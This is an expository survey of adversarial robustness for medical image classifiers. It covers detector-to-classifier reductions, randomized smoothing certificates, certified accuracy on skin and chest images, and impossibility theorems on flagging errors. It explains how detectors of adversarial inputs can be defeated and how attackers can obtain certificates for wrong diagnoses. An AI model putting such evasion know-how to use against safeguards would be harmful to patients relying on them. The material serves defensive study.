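Rejecting a perturbed image does not count as an error here, but rejecting an unaltered one does. Otherwise a program that rejected every image would get a perfect score.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses 90 of 100 unaltered lesions correctly, and some perturbation within the bound can reverse 60 of those diagnoses. Its robust risk is 70%. A detector then stops every harmful perturbation for 45 of the 60 lesions but rejects the unaltered images of 3 lesions that would have been safe. The errors are now the 10 misdiagnosed lesions, the 15 whose diagnoses an attacker can still reverse and the 3 false alarms, so the robust risk with rejection is 28%.

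### Turning a detector into a classifier

By the theorem, this detector yields a classifier with a robust risk of at most 28% at half the distance. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a diagnosis, return that diagnosis.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return the diagnosis of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

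For example, suppose the typical benign lesion is at 0 on a line and the typical malignant one is at 10. The detector outputs "benign" between −1 and 1, outputs "malignant" between 9 and 11, and rejects everything else. If ε = 6, an attacker who starts at 0 can reach any point from −6 to 6. The detector never outputs "malignant" in that range, so it is robust for this lesion. The same holds for the lesion at 10. The new classifier searches within a distance of 3.

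| Input | Detector | Accepted points within 3 | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | benign | no search needed | benign |
| 3 | rejects | 0 to 1, benign | benign |
| 5 | rejects | none | guesses |
| 6 | rejects | 9, malignant | malignant |
| 7 | rejects | 9 to 10, malignant | malignant |

If an attacker moves the benign lesion to 3, the detector rejects it without giving a diagnosis, while the classifier correctly labels it benign. The detector is still right to reject the lesion if the attacker moves it to 6, but the classifier finds a malignant point and wrongly labels the lesion malignant. This is why the classifier's guarantee covers only half the distance that the detector's does.

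The proof shows that whenever the new classifier fails on an image x at distance ε/2, the detector also fails on x at distance ε. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong diagnosis for some x̂ within ε/2 of x. This can happen in three ways.

- The detector accepted x̂ and gave the wrong diagnosis. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector has failed on x.
- The detector rejected x̂, and the search found an image x′ with a wrong diagnosis. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the detector gives a wrong diagnosis within ε of x and has failed again.
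- The search found nothing. But x itself is within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector must reject the unaltered image x, which also counts as a failure.

The classifier therefore fails on no more images than the detector does. It is also at least as accurate on unaltered images, because it copies every diagnosis the detector gives. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

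The theorem also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. For some artificial tasks, researchers have proved that any sufficiently accurate classifier must be unstable at some distance ε. A detector for the same task must then fail at 2ε, since otherwise it could be turned into a classifier that the proof rules out. (The paper puts the detector's limit at ε/2, but this seems to be a slip, because the theorem gives double the distance.) For these tasks, adding a rejection option can therefore at most double the perturbation size at which accuracy and stability conflict.

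### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr took 14 published detectors and estimated the robust risk with rejection of each as at most

false-positive rate + share of perturbed images missed + ordinary error rate

For example, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. These add up to 44%, so its robust accuracy was at least 56% for perturbations with a straight-line length of up to 4.0. If this held for every attack, the detector would yield a classifier with 56% accuracy under perturbations of up to 2.0, while the best classifier then known had 10%.

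The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers much better than the best then known, though none of the detectors' designers had claimed such an advance. It is much more likely that they tested against attacks that were too weak. Most tried only a few fixed attacks and assumed the results held for all attacks. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a real 8.

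One of the two exceptions was the noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues, whose results implied 66% accuracy, below the best classifier's 79%. An informed attack had already cut its detection rate to 0%. A detector can therefore pass this check and still fail completely, so the check is useful only for exposing implausibly good results. The check also needs error rates at a fixed threshold, so Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose designers reported only an AUROC.

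For methods with a mathematical guarantee, detection and classification were almost exactly as hard as the theorem suggests. The best certified classifier for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at up to 8/255. At 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### Where the theorem does not apply

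The new classifier's search makes it far too slow to use. If each of 150,528 pixel values can move by up to two brightness levels either way, there are 5^150,528 images to try, a number with about 105,000 digits. Following a gradient would be much faster but could miss the accepted image. So the theorem rules out a good detector only if even unlimited computing time for each image would not make classifiers much more stable.

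Tramèr thinks that more computing power probably would not make robust classification easier, but treats this as an open question. Adversarially trained networks can resist attacks on all their CIFAR-10 training photographs and still fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. The search that turns a detector into a classifier uses no extra training data.

Later work leaves this conclusion intact for diagnosis. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proved that a defence which does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. But the proof concerns specially built generative tasks, in which one input has many valid answers, and it relies on cryptographic assumptions. The earlier *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*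 (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) found that detecting harmful inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification, but that for at least one generative task a defender can answer them correctly without being able to detect them. Choosing between "benign" and "malignant" is classification, so the equivalence applies, though it might not apply to software that writes radiology reports.

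The theorem also concerns the worst perturbation within a fixed bound, so a detector that catches 95% of standard attacks does not contradict it. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a second photograph reverses a diagnosis. For realistic changes like that, Zhang and colleagues argue that probabilistic robustness is a more practical measure than worst-case robustness.

The theorem does not cover patches and stickers, because the usual measure of their size violates the triangle inequality. For example, one small patch in the top left corner can turn image A into image B, and another in the bottom right corner can turn B into C. A and C then differ in opposite corners, and no single small patch covers both.

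### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse theorem turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on the image, then searches all images within ε/2 for one that gets a different diagnosis. If it finds one, it rejects the image. Otherwise it returns the classifier's diagnosis.

Suppose a classifier on the same line labels points below 5 "benign" and points above 5 "malignant". With ε = 6, the detector rejects everything between 2 and 8, because those points are within 3 of the threshold. It accepts the unaltered lesions at 0 and 10. An attacker who starts at 0 can reach 6, where the classifier outputs "malignant", but the detector rejects that point.

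The general proof assumes that the classifier is robust at ε/2 for an image x, and that an attacker finds an image x̂ within ε of x that gets the wrong diagnosis. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. It gets the right diagnosis because the classifier is robust at that distance from x. So x̂ has a neighbour within ε/2 with a different diagnosis, and the detector rejects x̂.

This detector gains robustness but loses accuracy on unaltered images, because it rejects every image near a boundary, altered or not. Its accuracy on unaltered images equals the classifier's accuracy under attack. For the adversarially trained tissue classifier of Mouton and colleagues, accuracy would fall from 76% to 57% at best. The method would be useless for the 2018 skin classifier with a search distance of 0.02. An attack within that distance reversed every correct diagnosis, so the detector would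 reject every image that the classifier had diagnosed correctly, and any diagnosis it still gave would be wrong.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to a different feature of the theory, that it never penalizes rejecting a perturbed image, however small the perturbation. They examined a detector for handwritten digits that did well by the usual measures, rejecting only 1.8% of unaltered digits and reaching a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5% at a bound of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one perturbed version within a bound of 0.02. Camera noise might rarely trigger such rejections, because these perturbations are worst cases. But if a clinic used a detector like this, an attacker could send nearly every patient to a doctor.

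Chen and colleagues therefore count a rejection as an error if the perturbation is smaller than αε, where α is between 0 and 1. For two diagnoses, they show that a detector can then match the robust risk of a classifier at distance

ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

if it rejects every image within δε of the boundary. The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. With α = 0, this is ε/2, the same as in Tramèr's theorem. With α = 0.5 it is 0.75ε, and with α = 1 it is ε, so the advantage of being allowed to reject has gone. They also prove that for some data no detector can beat this bound. The factor of two is therefore the most that rejection can gain in the worst case, and a clinic that objects to needless referrals gets less.

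### Why the check rejects both images of a conflicting pair

Suppose two images of the same mole are no more than ε/2 apart, and the classifier labels one benign and the other malignant. The detector from the converse theorem searches around each image, finds the other, and rejects both. The points 4 and 6 on the line are such a pair. Because the check treats both images the same way, it can show that the outputs conflict but not which one is wrong.

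If the images are more than ε/2 apart but within ε, the check may accept one of them. For example, it rejects the point 6 and accepts the point 0. The accepted diagnosis is correct if the classifier is robust around the genuine image, but wrong if the classifier has confidently misdiagnosed that image.

To choose between two close images, a program needs further information, such as a biopsy result or, if the first diagnosis was right, a camera record of which file came first. A program with only the classifier and the two images can still check which diagnosis is most common among random neighbours of each image, as the noise test does.

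This works on some pairs but not others. Suppose the classifier on the line wrongly labels everything in a thin strip from 1.0 to 1.1 malignant. The points 0.95 and 1.05 then conflict, but 95% of the points within a distance of 1 of either are labelled benign, so the vote corrects the error. The vote doesn't resolve the conflict between 4.5 and 5.5. Within a distance of 1, 75% of the points around 4.5 are labelled benign and 75% of those around 5.5 are labelled malignant, so each point keeps its original label.

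An attacker who knows about the vote will look for a pair of the second kind, so the vote has no worst-case guarantee. The vote can also be wrong on a pair of the first kind, because the thin strip might be a real sign of a rare cancer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that earlier researchers had used similar votes as a defence without proving any guarantee.

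### Certificates from random noise

A practical version of the converse detector needs a fast way to find a certificate, a proof that no image within a given distance gets a different diagnosis. It can then reject every image for which it finds no certificate. This will include some stable images, because a method can fail to find a proof that exists.

Cohen and colleagues obtain certificates by replacing the classifier with a vote. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common diagnosis. If a share p_A of all possible noisy copies get the top diagnosis and at most p_B get any other, the result of the vote cannot change within a straight-line distance of

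R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this gives R = 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. With two diagnoses, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the perturbation and 2.33 standard deviations from the image. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves the image 2 standard deviations towards the boundary, and the top diagnosis still wins with 63% of the vote. A perturbation of length 0.6 moves it 2.4 standard deviations, past the boundary, and the diagnosis loses with 47%. No other classifier with the same vote can do worse, so the guarantee holds for any network.

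A distance of 0.58 is small for a full-size image. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over 150,528 values changes each by 0.58/√150,528, or about 0.0015, which is less than half a brightness level. The table compares this distance with other changes on the same scale.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Straight-line length |
|---|---|
| Certified radius with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99 | 0.58 |
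| Largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify with σ = 0.25 | 0.95 |
| One brightness level on every value | 1.5 |
| Two brightness levels on every value | 3.0 |
| 0.02 on every value | 7.8 |

The limit is 0.95 because nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same diagnosis, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. To certify against changes of two brightness levels on every value, σ would therefore have to be about 0.8, which is enough noise to nearly hide the picture. Cohen and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered everyday photographs fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1. They argue that larger images tolerate more noise because their visible shapes cover more pixels, but the noise may still hide a faint sign of disease.

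A certificate of this size does not cover a slight shift of the camera either. A shift that changes just two values at the edge of a mole by 120 brightness levels each changes the image by 0.67, which is more than the certified 0.58.

Smoothing also lets the program abstain, giving no diagnosis when the vote is too close. With 100 noisy copies and an allowed error of 0.1%, a vote of 70 to 30 is enough for a diagnosis, but 60 to 40 is not. On everyday photographs with σ = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force an abstention by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied. In a clinic this would waste a doctor's time, but that is better than a false diagnosis.

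A certificate needs many more copies than a diagnosis. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each photograph with 100,000 copies, whereas a diagnosis with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 photographs this way at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network to predict the result of the vote. The predicted radii have a conformal guarantee, which normally does not hold under attack.

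### Certified results on medical images

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the few certified results for medical images. Its system, HyCAS, adds random noise both to the image and inside the network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that get a correct diagnosis with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The table gives the results with σ = 0.25.

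| Images and method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, plain smoothing | 94.6% | 53.2% |
| Skin lesions, HyCAS | 97.2% | 60.5% |
| Chest X-rays, plain smoothing | 77.4% | 43.5% |
| Chest X-rays, HyCAS | 81.6% | 61.9% |

If the images were 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.5 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about a third of a brightness level. For nearly two in five images, even the better system could not guarantee a correct diagnosis against changes that small.

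These figures need some caution. The same paper reports 74.6% accuracy for HyCAS on unaltered skin lesions in its tests against ordinary attacks, so the two sets of tests must have differed in more than the attack. It also reports that plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 10.5% of skin lesions at a radius of 1.0, while the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is zero. Certifying an image at that radius takes more than 200,000 noisy copies at the usual confidence level.

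There is also a problem with Dhar and colleagues' proof of a second kind of certificate, which relies on a limit on how far the network can stretch the distance between two images. They show that each block of the network at most doubles this distance, and wrongly conclude that any stack of blocks also at most doubles it. Two blocks that can each double a distance can quadruple it together. The figures in the table depend on the noise level, so they presumably come from smoothing, which does not need this limit.

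Differences of a few points between certified systems may also be due to chance. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. But when a verification program tried to certify 100 digits for each network at a bound of 0.007, it succeeded for 54% on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points. On pictures of frost on Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share was up to 12 points. The largest improvement in the 11 papers they surveyed was under 10 points.

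The networks in that study were trained in the ordinary way, and networks trained for stability might vary less. Dhar and colleagues also used five random seeds. Still, a hospital should ask for a certified accuracy measured on the exact network it will use, because retraining the same design could produce a very different figure.

Most certificates cover only the diagnosis and not the confidence. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to fill this gap. For each confidence bin, they estimate how far the average confidence could drift from the accuracy under any perturbation of length up to 0.1. The limit for each bin is

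calibration error on unaltered images + allowance for chance + L · 0.1

where L is the steepest rate at which the confidence of any image in the bin changes with the pixels. Suppose a bin has 200 images, a calibration error of 0.03 and L = 1. The allowance for chance is about 0.10, so the limit is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.23. A stated confidence of 90% could then go with an accuracy of only 67%.

Across eight medical image collections, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins for the two smaller networks in the main test. It was loose, on average 0.32 to 0.50 from the actual error. It was also less reliable on three further collections where the test images differed from the calibration images. The limit may fail because Fillioux and colleagues measure L only at the images themselves, and confidence may change faster a short distance away. The method is therefore an estimate rather than a proof,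 and they describe it as an exploratory first step.

### Certificates for wrong diagnoses

None of these methods checks the diagnosis against the patient's true condition. If the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies of a melanoma image as benign, smoothing certifies "benign" with a radius of 0.58, the same radius it would give a harmless mole with the same percentage.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the certified radius is the distance within which no image gets a different output, although research papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the image is already an adversarial example, the nearest image with a different output may be the genuine one. An attacker who can make changes larger than the genuine image's certified radius can therefore produce an altered image with its own certificate.

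Smoothing often removes the conflict between two images' diagnoses. If either image has a certified radius greater than the distance between them, the vote must give both the same diagnosis, but that diagnosis may be wrong.

If the conflict remains, the clinic can't reliably settle it by trusting the image with the larger radius. Altered images tend to lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it. On the line with the threshold at 5, suppose an attacker moves a benign lesion from 4 to 8. The genuine image is 1 from the threshold and the altered one is 3 away, so the wrong diagnosis has the larger radius. Showing users the radius can also help an attacker learn how large a change to try.

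In their view, only a missing certificate gives dependable information, and it is a reason to have a doctor look at the case. In the HyCAS results for skin lesions, about 37% of the images had a correct diagnosis but no certificate at a radius of 0.5, so a clinic that followed this rule would refer more than a third of its patients even though their images had probably not been perturbed.

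## Proofs that some errors cannot be flagged by any algorithm

Tramèr's reduction compares detection with classification, so it doesn't show how hard either one is. A group of mathematicians around Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge has proved that for certain problems in optimisation and arithmetic, no algorithm can tell whether an answer is right, however long it runs. The most striking proof relies on problems with several correct answers, whereas a mole is either malignant or benign, so much less of this work applies to diagnosis than the headlines suggest.

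### Why a network of fixed size may have to be unstable

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.2) that for certain classification problems, every network of a given size that classifies well is unstable, although a network of another size is both accurate and stable. Size here means the number of layers and the number of units in each.

The proof uses data like the examples below, in which each "image" has only two numbers. If class 0 means benign and class 1 means malignant, the first five could be these.

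| Example | First number | Second number | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | benign |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.001 | malignant |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | benign |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.001 | malignant |
| 5 | 0.182 | 0 | benign |

The correct diagnosis depends only on the first number. It is malignant when 1 divided by that number, rounded up, is odd. For example, 1/0.400 is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so the diagnosis is malignant. A much easier rule, answering "malignant" whenever the second number is above 0.0005, also gets every example right. A tiny network can learn this rule, and it will be right on any number of new examples of the same kind. But the network is extremely unstable, because adding 0.001 to the second number makes it call every benign example malignant, while the correct diagnosis stays the same.

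A stable network has to ignore the second number and use the first, along which the diagnoses alternate in ever narrower stripes. With one hidden layer of ten units, the output as a function of the first number consists of at most 11 straight pieces. It can therefore cross the threshold at most 11 times, far too few for 100 alternating examples. A larger network can fit them, but more data brings more stripes, so the network has to grow with the data. Bastounis and colleagues therefore conclude that collecting more training images doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

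The second number is a nonrobust feature, and the paper cites the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as evidence that real networks learn such features. The paper also concludes that adversarial training must lower accuracy on these problems if it improves stability. This doesn't contradict the CT study that found no significant loss of accuracy, because the theorem doesn't imply that finding discs in plastic is one of these problems.

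The theorem is also weaker for real networks than it sounds. It applies once the training and test images together number at least

C · ( q · (N₁ + 1) · (N₂ + 1) ⋯ )^(3/2)

where q is the number of images that a single perturbation makes the network misclassify, N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers, and C is a constant of unstated size. (A second condition sets the probability that the result holds.) If C were 1, a million images and one hidden layer of ten units would guarantee about 900 failures with 99% probability, or 0.09% of the images. With 49 hidden layers of 100 units each, which is about the depth of ResNet-50, it would take more than 10^147 images to guarantee a single failure.

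No hospital has that many images, so the theorem can't explain why the 2018 skin classifier was unstable. The proof does give a clear example of how accuracy and instability can have the same cause. The experiments on nonrobust features are better evidence that this happens in trained networks.

### Good networks that no algorithm can compute

In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) prove that stable and accurate networks can exist even when no training method can find them. The paper, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, concerns reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, as in MRI.

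The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the image, A describes the scanner and e is noise, and many images fit the same data. A standard remedy is to look for an image with a simple description that also fits well, for instance by minimising

λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂

The first term is the sum of the absolute values in x, which favours images that need few non-zero numbers to describe them, and the second measures the misfit. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* first establishes that a network that solves such problems always exists. Whether an algorithm can find it depends on the accuracy required. For any whole number K above 2, there are classes of problems where all of the following hold:

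- No training algorithm can produce a network with K correct digits for every problem in the class. A randomised algorithm can't do so with a probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm can produce a network with K − 1 correct digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need.
- Some algorithm can produce a network with K − 2 correct digits from a fixed, small amount of data.

Colbrook's lecture slides, *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, give a numerical example with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. Each row of the table is a different class of problems. LISTA is an existing type of trained network, and FIRENET is the group's own design.

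| Largest error allowed | Error of LISTA | Error of FIRENET |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Both networks miss the target every time, and supplying the input to 30 binary digits instead of 10 makes almost no difference. But the barrier can lie at any level of accuracy. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an error of 0.3 could ruin a scan, while an error of 0.000003 would not matter. The theorem does not show where the barrier lies for a particular scanner, which a hospital would need to know.

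Accuracy can also conflict with stability for a simpler reason. Suppose two different images give almost the same measurements, perhaps because the scanner skipped the measurements that would distinguish them. A network that reconstructs both images accurately must change its output greatly in response to a very small change in the measurements. No training method can avoid this, because the data don't contain the missing information.

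Colbrook and colleagues prove that when the measurements do distinguish the images that are likely to occur, an algorithm can compute stable networks, which they call FIRENETs. The error of these networks shrinks exponentially with the number of layers until it reaches roughly the level of the noise. They also warn that stability alone is not enough. One network they trained on pictures of ellipses was quite stable, but it almost completely washed out an added detail that was unlike anything in its training set. If a stable network did the same to a small tumour, a radiologist could miss it.

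Researchers in medical imaging have taken the result as useful guidance rather than a final judgment. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) says the group's work established that reconstruction networks "can and cannot be computed under different conditions", and treats training accurate and stable ones as a difficult open task.

Similar results hold for classification and for training in general. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, even a randomised one, there are training sets where some network fits the images perfectly but the algorithm fails to compute that network's outputs. On those sets, the algorithm's outputs are off by nearly 0.25 with a probability as close to 1/2 as one likes. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the loss, even for a simple network. That result concerns only the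 weights, and a network with quite different weights might still give nearly the same diagnoses.

### A solver that reports success when it is wrong

Many numerical programs return an answer and an exit flag, which indicates whether the program succeeded. If a medical classifier had a perfect exit flag, a doctor could trust every diagnosis flagged as correct and review the rest.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, tested the exit flag of MATLAB, a widely used program for numerical computing, on a very small problem:

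minimise x₁ + x₂, subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0

One can read this as a choice between two treatments. The first delivers 1 unit of a drug per second, and the second delivers slightly less, 1 − δ. The patient needs 1 unit in total, as quickly as possible. The fastest option is to use only the first treatment for one second, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

The table shows how far MATLAB's solver was from this answer. An exit flag of 1 means success.

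| δ | Error, default method | Error, older method | Exit flag, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−1 | 0 | about 0 | 1 |
| 2^−24 | 0 | 0.00000007 | 1 |
| 2^−26 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 2^−28 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2^−30 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1 |

At δ = 2^−26, or about 15 billionths, the default method suddenly goes wrong but still reports success. The distance between "only the first treatment" and "only the second treatment" is √2, or about 1.4, so the solver has apparently returned the wrong treatment. MATLAB can store numbers much more finely than δ, so its precision is not the limit.

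This particular mistake would be harmless to a patient, because the second treatment would take about 15 billionths of a second longer. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić say explicitly that they measure the error in the solution x, not in the quantity being minimised, and many users care only about that quantity.

The second test is more worrying because it uses lasso, a statistical method that looks for a simple model with few variables, and lasso users usually do care which variables it selects. With its default settings, MATLAB's lasso command was off by 0.68 at δ = 2^−7, which is almost 1%, and gave no warning. Stricter settings fixed this case and produced a correct warning for several smaller values of δ, but at 2^−28 the answer was off by 1.17, again with no warning. With vastly more computing steps also allowed, the program took 23 minutes to get the right answer at 2^−15 and had produced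 nothing after 12 hours at 2^−20.

These tests reveal faults in one company's software. Better software might have fewer, but only a proof can show that no software can be free of them.

### Why no number of digits is enough

The proofs assume that a program can read its input only approximately. For any whole number k, it can obtain values within 2^−k of the true ones. This is realistic for numbers such as √2 or 1/3, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. There is no limit on how large k can be, but the program must eventually stop and give an answer.

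In a simplified version of the argument, both treatments deliver exactly 0.5 units per second. The patient needs two seconds in total, and any split between the treatments is correct. A program reads, say, 50 binary digits of each rate, finds no difference, and correctly answers "two seconds of the first treatment". Now suppose the second rate is raised by 2^−60. The first 50 digits can stay the same, so the program gives the same answer, but the only correct plan is now to use the second treatment alone. If the program had chosen the second treatment, a tiny increase in the first rate would have made its answer wrong, and an even split would be wrong after either increase. If the program reads more digits, a smaller change can still make its answer wrong.

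Choosing at random doesn't help much. Suppose that when the rates are equal, the program picks a plan close to the first treatment with probability a and one close to the second with probability b. Since a + b is at most 1, at least one of the two plans has probability 1/2 or less. A change in the rates too small for the program to detect can make that plan the only correct one, and the program still picks it at most about half the time.

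*The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* uses this kind of reasoning to prove theorems about linear programming, lasso and related methods. The results follow the same pattern as those for reconstruction networks. Algorithms cannot compute K correct digits, can compute K − 1 but with no limit on the time needed, and can compute K − 2 quickly. This holds even for inputs that are easy by the usual measures of numerical difficulty.

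### The exit flag theorem

Suppose, then, that a program Γ is meant to produce K correct digits and sometimes fails. Its exit flag is 1 on inputs where it succeeds and 0 where it does not. Theorem 5.1 of the same paper states that there are classes of inputs for which:

- no other algorithm can compute the exit flag of Γ on every input;
- no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2;
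- both statements remain true even if the checking algorithm also receives a correct solution, to within a small error.

The theorem assumes that Γ gives plausible answers, meaning that each is close to a correct solution for some input in the class. Without this condition, a checker could sometimes spot an error because the answer was implausible.

The third statement is surprising because having a correct answer is not always enough to check someone else's. In the example of the two treatments, suppose Γ always answers "only the first treatment", and a completely reliable source says that "only the second treatment" is correct. Γ is wrong if the second treatment is faster, but right if the two rates are exactly equal, because both answers are then correct. To tell these cases apart, the checker would have to establish that two numbers are exactly equal, which is impossible from any finite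 number of their digits.

Conversely, a perfect exit flag for this Γ would solve the original problem, because one could use the first treatment when the flag is 1 and the second when it is 0. Since a solution to the original problem doesn't give the flag in return, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić call the exit flag "strictly harder" than the problem itself.

The limit of 1/2 for random checkers has a similar explanation. If the rates are equal, the correct flag is 1, and if the second is slightly larger, the correct flag is 0. A checker that can't distinguish these cases outputs 1 with about the same probability, u, in both. It is right with probability u in the first case and 1 − u in the second, and one of these is at most 1/2. This limit applies to the worst input, so a checker could still be right on nearly all the inputs that anyone tries.

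### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

In 2024, some of the same mathematicians extended the argument to AI systems that answer questions in words. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, use a chemotherapy question as their example. A patient called Jen is to have two treatments with dosage rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second and needs a total dose of 1. How long should each last to keep the total time as short as possible? (The answer is two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first.)

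The same question can take many forms because a number can be described in infinitely many ways. The rate 1/2 could appear as "1 divided by 2" or as a short computer program that prints its digits. In the paper, a system reasons consistently if it answers correctly however the question is phrased. The paper's paradox has five parts, of which these matter here.

**Part I.** For some collections of problems, there is an AI that never gives a wrong answer, provided that each problem has only one wording. In the treatments example, only the problem with equal rates has several correct answers. A program could memorise the wording of that problem and one correct answer to it. For every other problem, it could compare the digits of the two rates until they differ, which must happen eventually.

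According to Part II, an AI that has to accept every wording and always answer will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. There are infinitely many ways to describe two equal rates, and no program can recognise them all.

According to Part III, detecting these wrong answers is strictly harder than solving the problems, even with access to correct solutions. No random checker can detect them with probability above 1/2 on every input. If a random checker does better than 1/2 on every problem in some collection, it can be rewritten as a non-random program that is always right on that collection. The paper concludes that an AI can't be "almost sure".

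**Part V.** There is a trustworthy AI that accepts every wording of a question, provided it may answer "I don't know". The user gives it a question and a time limit. Within that time it either answers "I know", with a correct answer and a correct explanation, or answers "I don't know".

Applied to the two treatments, the algorithm in Part V reads the digits of both rates until it determines which is larger or runs out of time. Suppose it reads one binary digit of each rate per second. If the rates differ by 2^−40, it finds the difference and answers within a one-minute limit. If they differ by 2^−100, it returns "I don't know" after one minute, but a two-minute limit is enough for it to answer. If the rates are equal, it returns "I don't know" whatever the limit.

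The time limit is essential because, as the paper proves, no program can work out in advance which questions it will never be able to answer. It can only try for a limited time and then stop.

"I know" here comes with a proof, which makes it much stronger than a high diagnostic probability. The classifier that called the altered mole malignant with 100% confidence was wrong. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, likewise distinguishes the theorem's "I don't know" from a language model's abstention based on confidence, and notes that current language models do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. He still takes the theorem as support for changing how tests are scored. On a common multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so the test rewards guessing. That seems a good argument for changing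 the scoring, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues also tested 2024 chatbots, including GPT-4o and Gemini Advanced. Both solved one version of the chemotherapy problem, got another wrong, and misjudged a proposed answer even when given a correct one to compare it with. These examples illustrate the theorem but are poor evidence for it. Chatbots make arithmetic mistakes for many ordinary reasons, and these models are now old.

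### What changes when only one diagnosis is right

The 2024 paper applies its results very broadly, listing healthcare first among the sectors where problems of this kind occur. The University of Cambridge quotes Hansen calling instability a major liability in areas such as disease diagnosis. *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* (Colbrook, 2022) concludes that AI "is only reliable in specific areas, using specific methods", but stresses that not all AI is inherently flawed.

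The "strictly harder" result doesn't apply to the diagnosis of a mole, because it requires a problem with more than one correct answer. The paper describes problems with several solutions as the key ingredient, and gives "name a prime number" as an example, where knowing one correct answer doesn't mean knowing them all. If a lesion is either malignant or benign, a checker that knows the truth can compare it with the output. A biopsy that establishes the diagnosis therefore also establishes which of two conflicting outputs is wrong.

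For linear programming and one related method, the exit flag theorem in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem* also covers a different class of inputs, where no algorithm can compute the exit flag on its own but an algorithm with access to the true solution can. This case is closer to a disputed diagnosis than the theorem's better-known statement is.

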